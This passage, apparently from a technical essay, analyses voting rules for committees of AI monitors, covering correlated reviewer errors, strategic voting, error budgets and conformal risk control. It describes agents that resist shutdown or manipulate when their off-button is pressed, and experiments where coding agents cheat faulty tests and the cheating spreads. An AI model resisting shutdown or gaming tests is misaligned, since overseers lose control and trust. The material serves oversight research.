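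3. The average contribution is then at most 2*q* + 5*D*. The average cost is four hours times the overall chance of the project, or 4*q* + 2*D*. Contributions can cover the cost only if *q* is at most 1.5*D*, which makes the overall chance of the project at most 2*D*.

In a large group, *D* must be small, because one person's report seldom determines the outcome. *D* is at most the probability of the most likely number of heads when each other member tosses a coin.

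| Members | Highest possible *D* | Highest possible chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17.6% | 35% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Ledyard and Palfrey also show that, without the veto, the committee can hold a vote and then share the work equally or draw lots for it. In the example, the committee should go ahead if at least a quarter of the members vote yes. Nobody benefits from lying, because going ahead gives members who save ten hours an overall gain of six, while those who save only two hours lose two overall. A veto would have prevented that loss.

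These calculations rely on known probabilities for members' values. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, finds a similar failure without assuming those probabilities. A firm that wants to make a profit designs the payments to make its worst possible result as good as it can be, then does the same for its second-worst result, and so on. Suppose a project costs half a point per member, and 90 members out of 100 value it at one point while the rest don't value it at all. The project is worth 90 points in total and costs 50, but under the firm's payments its chance of going ahead is at most one in 1,024.

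The problem disappears if even the least enthusiastic member gains more than an equal share of the cost, because everyone will then pay that share. This is why large packages can succeed where single projects fail. Nearly every member gains from a package of 900 proposals, so there is almost no one to compensate and little reason to ask how much anybody gains. The problem also disappears if the committee can check what its members want. Colleagues can exaggerate how much trouble a new library would cause them, but a designer who writes the members' utility functions already knows what each one would lose.

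### Gaps that somebody wants to keep

Some researchers want to keep gaps in an agent's preferences because a gap could make the agent safe to switch off. An agent that prefers staying on may resist shutdown, and one that prefers being off may try to get itself shut down. Exact indifference is unstable, because any small improvement to one outcome would make the agent prefer it, whereas a gap can persist after such an improvement. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length. Such an agent may prefer making more paperclips before a given shutdown time, but it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one.

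In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown. If it allows the shutdown, it has a 90% chance of being shut down early, after making one paperclip, and a 10% chance of being shut down late, after making three. Resisting raises the chance of a late shutdown to 90% but takes the time needed to make one paperclip, so the agent makes none if the shutdown is early and two if it is late. An ordinary maximiser resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. It would make one fewer paperclip by resisting in both cases, so it allows the shutdown.

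The agent's preferences work like a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time, so the contract argument would threaten the design. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (Wentworth, 2023) describes an agent that prefers outcome *A*₂ to *A*₁, where its off-button is unpressed in both, and has no preference between either of them and *B*, where the button is pressed. To reach *A*₂ more often, the agent could commit to having the button pressed in some cases that would have led to *A*₁ and to preventing the press in some cases that would have led to *B*. The button would be pressed as often as before, but the presses would no longer happen when the humans wanted them.

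Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers the claim that gaps in preferences make agents wasteful. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no preference between either of them and anchovy. If it swapped pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, it would end up with a pizza it likes less than its first. Petersen's rule prevents this by having the agent compare whole plans and reject any plan if another available one leads to something it prefers. It can therefore keep the pepperoni or end with anchovy, but it can't go on to mushroom. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

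Thornley makes a similar point about agents that make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, because the agent's choice depends on what happened earlier as well as on its current options. Thornley replies that a designer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it clearly can.

Neither answer fully deals with the pizza contract, which offers better odds instead of a sure gain. The committee should sign if it goes by the overall odds, since the contract gives it a higher chance of pepperoni, a lower chance of mushroom and the same chance of everything else. But it may refuse if it compares outcomes case by case, because the contract never turns a final mushroom pizza into a pepperoni one, whatever offers arrive. The contract sometimes replaces mushroom with anchovy and sometimes exchanges anchovy and pepperoni, and the committee has no preference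 about any of these swaps. Philosophers disagree about which test is right. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must go by the odds, which favours Wentworth and Lorell.

Another dispute is whether an agent with gaps would gradually come to act as if it had none. Petersen argues it would not. If a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare hay with water and walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Petersen also proves limits on how far the gaps can close when the agent discovers choices it had not foreseen. Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the moment when the agent chooses its plan. An agent that picks a plan at random and then follows it might pick one that keeps its off-button from being pressed, and it would then stop its operators from interfering.

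Thornley's reply to Wentworth seems the strongest defence of the shutdown design. A contract can fill gaps in an agent's preferences, but it cannot reverse a preference the agent already has. If resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at every possible shutdown time, the agent already prefers not to resist, so there is no gap to fill. This defence requires that resistance always leaves the agent worse off in this way, and that the agent gives every shutdown time some probability whatever it does. Thornley expects any competent agent to meet the second condition.

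### Members who reserve judgement

So far, the gaps have come from disagreement between members who each know what they want, but a member may also be unsure. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) gives each member a set of utility functions instead of one. A member considers one option at least as good as another only if all their functions agree, and otherwise reserves judgement.

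Suppose the programmer and the colleague prefer the new testing library, while the officer cannot tell whether it would make the project more or less secure. The usual Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the officer does not consider the library at least as good as doing without it. But no member considers doing without the library at least as good as having it. Kurata and Nakamura propose that the group also follow a *Pareto\** principle, under which it must not consider *x* at least as good as *y* if no member does.

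Their main theorem describes what this requires when the group also has a set of utility functions. It assumes there are two outcomes that every function of every member ranks the same way. For every way of picking one function from each member's set, the group's set must contain a weighted sum of the chosen functions, with no negative weights, at least one positive weight, and possibly an added constant. The group therefore can't ignore any combination of its members' doubts. An earlier theorem by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon shows that the usual Pareto principle instead requires every function in the group's set to be a weighted sum of some such combination, but lets the group leave combinations out. If all members have the same set of functions, the two principles together require the group to have that set too.

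Pareto\* therefore limits how many gaps a contract may fill. If every member of a committee reserves judgement between two options, the group must not consider either at least as good as the other. A single utility function always ranks one option at least as high as the other, so this committee cannot adopt such a function without violating Pareto\*.

Pareto\* lets the committee reserve judgement too, so it doesn't have to install the library. If it then keeps the baseline by default, the officer's doubt has the same effect as a veto. Under the strict rule, each utility function in the officer's set acts like a separate member, so an officer with more doubts blocks more actions. Trading cannot easily remove such objections, because the officer doesn't know how much compensation to ask for.

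## What decides between the rules

A committee can refer blocked decisions to a human while keeping all its vetoes, tolerate small losses, require several objections, ration vetoes, or let its members trade. The best rule depends mainly on whether the members make the same mistakes, how many of them can recognise a given harm, whether the baseline is safe, and whether members object sincerely.

### Whether members make the same mistakes

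If ten reviewers each miss 40% of harmful actions, together they miss 0.01% if they judge independently, but 20% if they share one verdict half the time. A 40% miss rate is realistic for a single reviewer. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models built to detect harmful text and found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this was true even of models from different companies. Better reviewers therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share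 of their mistakes are the same.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The study uses this overlap to calculate the effective number of independent votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.39, nine models count as 2.2 votes, and adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/φ, or 2.6.

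That formula applies to majority votes. For vetoes, a better guide is the model in Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, which they fitted to 174,384 votes by 28 language models. In this model, each reviewer gives a proposal a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cutoff. The scores of open models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. For repeated runs of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking one model ten times is little better than asking it once.

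Suppose ten reviewers each miss 40% of harmful actions and object to 5% of acceptable ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, together they would miss about 8% of harmful actions and block 22% of acceptable ones. If their errors were independent, they would miss 0.01% and block 40%. The real miss rate may be higher than 8%, because correlations between pairs tend to understate how often everyone fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as the pairwise correlations predicted.

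Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 in one of their tests. If both reviewers are wrong 25% of the time, that reduces shared errors from 13% to 11%. Reducing both error rates to 20% while leaving ρ at 0.36 would do more, bringing shared errors down to 9.8%. In the tests themselves, mixing families changed the rate of shared errors by less than a percentage point, and not always for the better.

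Li and Hai point out that unanimous approval can also be a bad sign when members' verdicts are more closely linked on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose the ten reviewers judge acceptable actions independently but share a verdict on half of the harmful ones, perhaps because somebody has disguised them well. Nobody objects to 60% of the acceptable actions and 20% of the harmful ones, a ratio of three to one. Exactly one member objects to 32% of the acceptable actions but only 0.08% of the harmful ones, a ratio of about 400 to one. Full vetoes would then block the actions with exactly one objection, which are the most likely to be safe.

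When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, a few good ones with full vetoes do nearly as well as many, and adding a different kind of check, such as running the program's tests, helps more than adding another model. The reviewers should also differ from the agent. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, one of the weaker models could hardly tell its own correct database queries from its incorrect ones, though the strongest models reviewed their own work well.

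Measuring shared mistakes normally requires cases with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of them without knowing the answers. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If two models accept both claims, they share a mistake, because one of the claims must be false. The check cannot detect shared mistakes when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

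### When members see each other's conduct

Members who start out independent may not stay that way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass the test.

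In the basic experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

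These agents were writing code, not voting on other agents' actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about committees. But suppose each of five reviewers wrongly approves 7% of harmful actions when working alone, and 94% of those that an earlier reviewer has approved. All five would approve 5.5% of harmful actions if they voted in turn and saw each other's votes, but fewer than two in a million if they voted separately.

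Agents also influenced each other for the better. In another of Vaid's experiments, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent posted a warning, and only two after a second warning. A committee could benefit from both effects by collecting every member's verdict before letting members discuss the action.

Starting each review in a new conversation may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

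The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating would start to spread by itself.

### Harms that only one member can see

Requiring several objections works only if several members can recognise the harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Several members of a general committee might therefore object to a violent text, while only a financial specialist objects to ruinous investment advice.

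Averaging members' scores has a similar weakness. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that when one member of a panel consistently overlooks dangerous failures, averaging makes the panel's result more lenient too.

A mixed rule lets any member block an action on grounds within their own field, and otherwise blocks it only if several members object. Suppose a committee has ten members, each with a different speciality, and sets that threshold at three objections. Each member wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable actions, 1% because of a supposed problem in their own field and 4% for other reasons. Some harms are visible to everyone, and each member objects to 60% of them. Others are visible only to one specialist, who objects to 60% of them, while the other nine treat them like acceptable actions.

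| Rule | Acceptable actions blocked | Missed harms that everyone can see | Missed harms that one specialist can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vetoes | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |
| Two objections | 8.6% | 0.17% | 75% |
| Three objections | 1.2% | 1.2% | 95% |
| Mixed | 10% | 1.2% | 36% |

The mixed rule blocks only slightly more acceptable actions than a threshold of two, but misses half as many specialist harms. Full vetoes miss even fewer, though only because other members' mistaken objections happen to stop some of those harms. A better way to reduce the 36% is to have two independent specialists in the same field among the ten members, which would lower it to about 15%.

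In the overnight software job, the security officer could have a full veto on security matters, while it would take two objections to block an action on other grounds. The agent could then reformat the files, which only the colleague opposes, but could not delete the branches or release without the safety check. It still could not install the testing library, because the officer's objection to it is about security. This rule permits one more useful action than full vetoes do, and no harmful ones.

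Someone other than the members has to decide what belongs to each field. If members could claim that every objection was within their speciality, the mixed rule would again give every member a full veto.

Specialists may also exaggerate the importance of their own field. *Search Committees* (Moldovanu and Shi, 2010) models two specialists who must both approve a job candidate. One can judge only theoretical skill and the other only practical skill. Both care about both skills, but each gives more weight to the one they can judge. The more lopsided these weights are, the higher each sets the standard in their own field, the longer the search takes and the worse off both are. Unlike two generalists who can judge both skills, the specialists reject candidates who are brilliant at only one and accept some who are moderately good at both.

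Yet a specialist who could decide alone does better by giving the other specialist a veto, provided their interests overlap enough and searching doesn't take too much effort. The right response to partisan specialists may therefore be to keep their vetoes and have each tolerate small losses in their own field.

A designer could find out how many members can see a given harm by counting the objections to actions already known to be harmful. If many of those actions drew only one objection, and it usually came from the relevant specialist, raising the threshold for everyone would be dangerous.

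### When doing nothing also causes harm

All the arguments for strictness assume that blocking an action does little damage. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers at night sees signs that an intruder is copying customer data, and proposes disconnecting the server. Half of such alarms are real. A needless disconnection does 10 points of damage, because customers cannot use the service until morning, and leaving the server connected during a real intrusion does 100. Ten independent members each object to 5% of justified disconnections and 60% of needless ones.

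The next table compares this case with an ordinary task in which half the proposals are acceptable. In that task, blocking an acceptable proposal loses one point and carrying out a harmful one loses 100.

| Objections needed to block | Average loss, ordinary task | Average loss, possible intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 0.83 |
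| No committee | 50 | 5 |

For the ordinary task, even the strictest committee is far better than none. For the possible intrusion, a committee with full vetoes does four times as much damage as an agent that disconnects the server at every alarm. The committee blocks 40% of the justified disconnections, and each block leaves the data exposed.

*Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) describes the general trade-off. If λ₁ is the loss from wrongly acting and λ₂ is the loss from wrongly keeping the status quo, one should act when the probability that acting is right exceeds λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). This threshold is 99% in the ordinary task and 9% in the possible intrusion.

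Judging by Li and Hai's votes, the relative seriousness of the two errors seems to matter more than correlations between the models when choosing a threshold. Choosing it by seriousness alone, while treating the models as independent, reduced the average loss from 60.3 under majority voting to 52.5 on their scale. Taking the correlations into account reduced it only slightly further, to 50.8.

If the members are theories, letting them veto inaction too does not solve the problem. One theory predicts that the alarm is false and another that it is real. If the first could veto disconnecting the server and the second could veto leaving it connected, the agent would have no option left, although the server has to be either connected or not. The agent can instead compare the worst cases, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. Disconnecting loses at most 10 points and waiting loses up to 100, so the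 agent disconnects the server. Rationed vetoes also avoid this deadlock, since doing nothing is then one more option that members can strike out.

A better baseline may be easier to find than a better voting rule. If the agent could stop all outgoing data while it wakes an engineer, the committee could safely be strict again. The engineer must be able to answer quickly, because a referral that waits until morning has the same effect as doing nothing.

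The safety of the baseline may also depend on what else the agent could propose. In Moldovanu and Shi's model, a committee that turns down a candidate has to keep searching, so the value of the baseline is what the committee expects from the next candidates minus the search cost. A veto does little harm if a better proposal will arrive in a minute, but much more if the opportunity will be gone.

### Members who suppress their objections

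These calculations assume that members object whenever they see a problem. But in a committee where everyone has a veto, a member with doubts may reason that their vote matters only if all the others approve. If the others are competent, their approval suggests that the doubts are mistaken, so the member approves too. If everyone reasons this way, the committee may approve something that most members had doubts about.

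Feddersen and Pesendorfer worked out the consequences for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). When conviction requires a unanimous vote, every juror has a veto over it. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, each juror's private impression is right 80% of the time, and jurors want to convict only if they are at least 90% sure. Jurors who think the defendant is guilty always vote to convict. The others vote to convict with probability σ, which must leave them indifferent between the two votes.

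To find σ, let *g* be the chance that a juror votes to convict a guilty defendant, which is 0.8 + 0.2σ, and let *h* be the chance for an innocent one, which is 0.2 + 0.8σ. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent, but assumes that the other *n* − 1 jurors vote to convict, is exactly 90% sure of guilt when (*g*/*h*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 36. For 12 jurors, σ is 58%, so more than half of the jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote to convict.

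| Jurors | Guilty convicted, sincere votes | Guilty convicted, strategic votes | Innocent convicted, sincere votes | Innocent convicted, strategic votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 43% | 0.16% | 0.36% |
| 12 | 6.9% | 35% | 4 in a billion | 0.69% |
| 100 | practically none | 31% | practically none | 0.82% |

If jurors vote sincerely, the range of permitted actions shrinks to nothing as the jury grows. Strategic jurors object less often in a larger jury, so some actions remain permitted. But adding jurors also stops improving protection for the innocent, and a strategic jury of 100 convicts more innocent people than one of four.

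Committees of specialists can behave in the same way. Name Correa and Yildirim (2020), in *Biased Experts, Majority Rule, and the Optimal Composition of Committee*, prove that experts who care about more than their own field lower their standards as a proposal needs more approvals. Suppose each of *n* members privately scores a proposal in their own field, with every score from −1 to 1 equally likely, and all of them want to accept it if the average score is above zero. Each approves if their own score is above some cutoff *t*. If all the others approve, their scores average (1 + *t*)/2, so a member is indifferent when

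*t* + (*n* − 1)(1 + *t*)/2 = 0.

This gives *t* = −(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so each member objects only to the worst 1/(*n* + 1) of proposals in their field. A committee of ten then permits 39% of proposals, and a committee of any size permits at least about 37%. If members objected to every score below zero, a committee of ten would permit one proposal in 1,024. However, only about 57% of the proposals that a strategic committee of 100 permits are better than the baseline, compared with 50% with no committee.

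People do vote strategically to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a task like a jury's. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information indicated innocence. The theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts, and unanimity led to fewer wrong convictions than majority rule.

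The theory also depends on what happens after an objection. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model. If a split vote leads to a mistrial, a juror who objects does not set a possibly guilty defendant free. The paper identifies conditions under which jurors then vote sincerely, and proves that unanimity is the best rule under those conditions. Referring blocked actions to a human should have a similar effect, because a member with doubts can object without ending the matter.

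Members may be less open with each other if their interests differ. According to Li and Suen, members can share all their information before the vote under any rule if their preferences are identical, but under no rule if their preferences are known to differ. When members are unsure of each other's preferences, majority voting sometimes allows full sharing where unanimity does not.

A committee can also let members express doubt without blocking a change. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, study rules under which a member can vote for a change, vote against it or veto it. The change passes if enough members vote for it and nobody vetoes it. A member who only suspects a problem can vote against the change, and one who is sure to suffer from it can veto it. They prove that these rules are better for everyone than the usual forms of unanimity.

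### Members who hold out

Buchanan and Tullock warned that members may also object to something they want, in order to get more in return. Suppose a change would save the group 100 hours, and each of ten members demands 12 hours of favours for agreeing to it. The demands total 120 hours, so the change fails, even though everyone could have gained ten hours. With an objection threshold of three, the agent needs only eight approvals, and those eight members would demand 96 hours, which is less than the change would save.

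Moldovanu and Shi quote an account of the committees that set technical standards, which seek more agreement than a simple majority. Members often arrive with interests in incompatible designs, and they hold out against each other while users wait. But delay can also help. Li and Suen describe a model of repeated voting in which the prospect of a damaging delay makes members reveal more of what they know, and everyone can end up better off than after a single vote.

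Holding out is mainly a problem with people and with agents that pursue their own goals, because simple classifiers and theories that estimate the chance of harm have nothing to gain from favours. Language models may still respond to the voting rule. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In teams whose instructions omitted that sentence and whose shared record was empty, 4 of 68 agents cheated. A designer could test for strategic voting by giving reviewers the same cases twice, first as the only reviewer and then after telling them that nine others must also approve. If they object less often the second time, the committee is weaker than their individual error rates suggest.

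## Setting the strictness from data

A designer can tune a committee on past proposals labelled as harmful or acceptable. Each record should include every member's verdict, because if the agent stops asking after the first objection, nobody can tell how much the objections overlap. People also have to label the blocked proposals, because an action that never happened has no outcome to observe. The designer then tunes the committee on some of the records and checks it on the rest.

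A system's miss rate can depend heavily on whether referrals to a human count as catches. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of pattern-matching rules and four language models on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of them harmful. One model missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower figure applies only if a human is there to review the referrals.

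### Dividing an error budget

The simplest way to choose a strictness is to set a limit for the whole committee and divide it among the members. Suppose 20 members have full vetoes and together may block at most 10% of acceptable actions. If their errors are independent, each member may wrongly object to a share *p* of these actions, where (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 90%, so *p* is about 0.53%. This is the *Šidák correction*. The *Bonferroni correction* divides 10% by 20 and allows each member 0.5%. It keeps the committee within its limit even if the errors are related, because the share of acceptable actions the committee blocks can't exceed the sum of the shares its members object to.

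This makes each member miss many more harmful actions. Suppose members score actions for danger, and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and acceptable actions. If a member who objects to 5% of acceptable actions catches 60% of harmful ones, the same member catches only 25% of harmful ones when allowed to object to only 0.53% of acceptable actions.

The designer could instead leave each member at 5% and require three objections. The next table compares these choices for 20 independent members.

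| Rule | Acceptable actions blocked | Missed harms that everyone can see | Missed harms that one member can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vetoes, 5% each | 64% | Practically none | 15% |
| Full vetoes, 0.53% each | 10% | 0.28% | 67% |
| Three objections, 5% each | 7.5% | 0.0005% | 83% |

Requiring three objections is better for harms that everyone can see, and smaller budgets with full vetoes are better for harms that only one member can see.

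The budget doesn't have to be split equally. If the security officer may wrongly object to 5% of acceptable actions and the other 19 members share the remaining 5%, the committee misses only 38% of the harms that the officer alone can see, but 74% of those that only one of the others can see. The designer therefore has to know whose area the worst harms are likely to fall in.

### What a missed harm has to cost

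A budget for false objections doesn't account for how bad the missed harms are. To include this, the designer can express the severity of a missed harm as a number of lost tasks, where each blocked acceptable action counts as one lost task.

Lowering the objection threshold from two to one affects only the actions that draw exactly one objection, which the committee used to permit and now blocks. The change is worthwhile if permitting one harmful action is worse than blocking *r* acceptable ones, where *r* is the number of acceptable actions in this group for every harmful one. If 1% of a million proposals are harmful, the objections of the ten members, who each object to 5% of acceptable actions and 60% of harmful ones, would divide the proposals as follows.

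| Objections drawn | Acceptable actions | Harmful actions | Acceptable actions per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312,000 | 16 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 74,000 | 106 | 700 |
| 3 | 10,400 | 425 | 24 |
| 4 | 955 | 1,115 | 0.9 |

Full vetoes are best only if a missed harm is worse than losing about 20,000 tasks. Requiring two objections is best if a missed harm is as bad as losing between 700 and 20,000 tasks, and requiring three is best between 24 and 700. Below 24, the committee should require at least four. Each boundary is 28.5 times the next one down, so a rough estimate of how bad a missed harm is will usually be enough to choose the threshold.

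The boundaries depend on how many proposals are harmful. If only 0.1% are harmful, the boundaries are about ten times higher, and full vetoes are worthwhile only when a missed harm is as bad as losing more than 200,000 tasks. If 10% are harmful, full vetoes are worthwhile from about 1,800 tasks and a threshold of two from about 63.

Dependence between members can matter even more. In Li and Hai's model, when members' hidden scores have a correlation of 0.6, full vetoes become the best choice once a harmful action is as bad as about 160 lost tasks, instead of 20,000. Requiring two objections to block an action becomes the best choice at about 70. This is because a lone objection is less likely to be a mistake when the judgments of the nine members who approved are correlated.

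But some kinds of dependence don't change the boundaries. They stay at 700 and 20,000 if, for both kinds of action, the members share a single verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise. Members who share a verdict never split nine to one, so every lone objection comes from the half of cases they judge independently.

Counting real cases avoids the need to model the dependence between members, but the important cases are rare. If members are independent, a harmful action that draws exactly one objection turns up about once in 64,000 proposals, and only once in 636 even among harmful actions alone. The choice between one objection and two will therefore often have to be made using a model.

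### Tuning the joint rule on labelled cases

*Conformal risk control* sets the strictness in a way that guarantees a limit on the average error rate, without assuming that members are independent or that their estimates are accurate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the method for machine-learning models in general. A designer who wants a committee to miss at most a share α of harmful actions could apply it as follows.

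1. Collect *n* harmful actions of the kind the committee will face, with each member's estimate of the danger.
2. Control the committee's strictness with one dial, such as the estimate above which a member objects. Making the dial stricter must never let through an action that the committee blocked before.
3. At each setting, count the number *k* of these actions that the committee would permit.
4. Choose the most lenient setting at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α.

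With 999 harmful actions and a limit of 1%, the committee may permit up to nine of them. The 1 added in the formula allows for the case where the committee also permits the next harmful action.

The proof compares this setting with the one the designer would choose if the next action were already in the collection. With that second setting, the committee would permit at most a share α of the *n* + 1 actions. The setting from step 4 is at least as strict, because it is chosen for the worst possible unseen action. If the actions are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the unseen action is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so the chance that the committee permits it is at most α.

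This is an average over all the collections the designer might have drawn, so a particular committee can do worse. With 999 actions and finely graded estimates, the true miss rate would usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The proof also requires that the error rate never rises as the committee gets stricter. The share of harmful actions that the committee misses meets this condition, but the share of permitted actions that are harmful may not, because a stricter setting can remove more good actions than bad ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the error can almost reach its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to some error rates that don't meet the condition, by instead requiring a limit on how much the result can depend on any single case.

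Tuning the committee as a whole is important because it can miss more harmful actions than any of its members does. Suppose three members each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the committee blocks an action when two of them object. If every action that one member misses is also missed by exactly one other, the committee misses 15%, even though each member is within a 10% limit. If any member could block an action alone, the committee would never miss more than its best member does, but it would probably be stricter than necessary.

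In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with language models that chose the better of two chatbot replies or abstained. Some models gave much more extreme scores than others, so with a single cutoff, the models with less extreme scores almost never gave a verdict. The researchers first found a suitable cutoff for each model, then multiplied all the cutoffs by one number, which they tuned on the models' joint vote. In tests on 1,800 pairs that people had labelled, their method accepted more verdicts than the other methods that had a valid guarantee.

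*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal risk control to agents that operate a mobile phone. One model estimates the danger of each tap or typed message, and a calibrated cutoff determines whether the agent may go ahead. If an action is blocked, a second model asks the user, tells the agent to reconsider or stops the task. On 150 harmful tasks, the agent's harm rate was 4.4% with these checks and 3.6% without them, but a measure of how often the system handled the whole task correctly rose from 44% to 80%. The system intervened unnecessarily 19% of the time on those tasks and 0.4% of the time on 150 harmless ones.

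Feng and colleagues limit the share of all proposals that are both harmful and carried out. This limit has the same weakness as the guarantee in CIVeX. If 1% of proposals are harmful, carrying out every proposal without a committee still meets a 1% limit.

A designer who wants to limit the error rate among the actions carried out can first calculate the minimum share of proposals that must be blocked. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives this minimum for any system as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the error rate without blocking and α is the limit. If 5% of proposals are harmful and at most 1% of the permitted ones may be, even a perfect committee must block about 4% of proposals, and a real one will have to block more.

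### Changed conditions and rare harms

The guarantee fails if new actions differ from the labelled ones. Suppose 5% of the harmful actions are of a kind missing from the collection, and the committee misses them all. It could then miss nearly 6% of harmful actions despite a limit of 1%. Kotte tuned language models on one dataset and used them on another where their error rate without abstention was above the limit. The models broke the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers, and adjusting the cutoff along the way didn't help. Such adjustments did work when conditions changed gradually, reducing the rate of violations from 60% to 4% in one test.

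Rare harms are a problem even if nothing changes. With *n* cases, the smallest limit that conformal risk control can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and none of them may pass. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tried to guarantee separate limits for different parts of an agent's commands, such as the recipient of a payment. They had 145 to 531 examples of such targets for each language model, enough for limits of 0.2% to 0.7%. For passwords and other credentials, they had at most 22 examples, and the smallest possible limit averaged 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

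A single limit for everything can hide this problem. If targets make up 12% of the parts, an overall limit of 1% allows errors in about 8% of targets. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, Rahman and colleagues measured a total error rate of only 2.9%, yet every attack on a target succeeded. They recommend setting a separate limit for each type and combining the rarest dangerous types into one group. In a test with a 1% limit for targets, at most 0.3% of targets had errors, but this protection held the agents' score for useful work to only 9% to 15%.

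### Adjusting after each outcome

A committee can also change its strictness while the agent works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each action and the baseline. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between these two scores, and the agent chooses the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. After each action, λ changes by

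η × (loss − α),

where η sets the size of the steps, α is the target rate of harm, and the loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 safe ones lower it. The two balance when one action in 20 is harmful. If harm is more frequent than that, λ keeps rising until the agent chooses the baseline.

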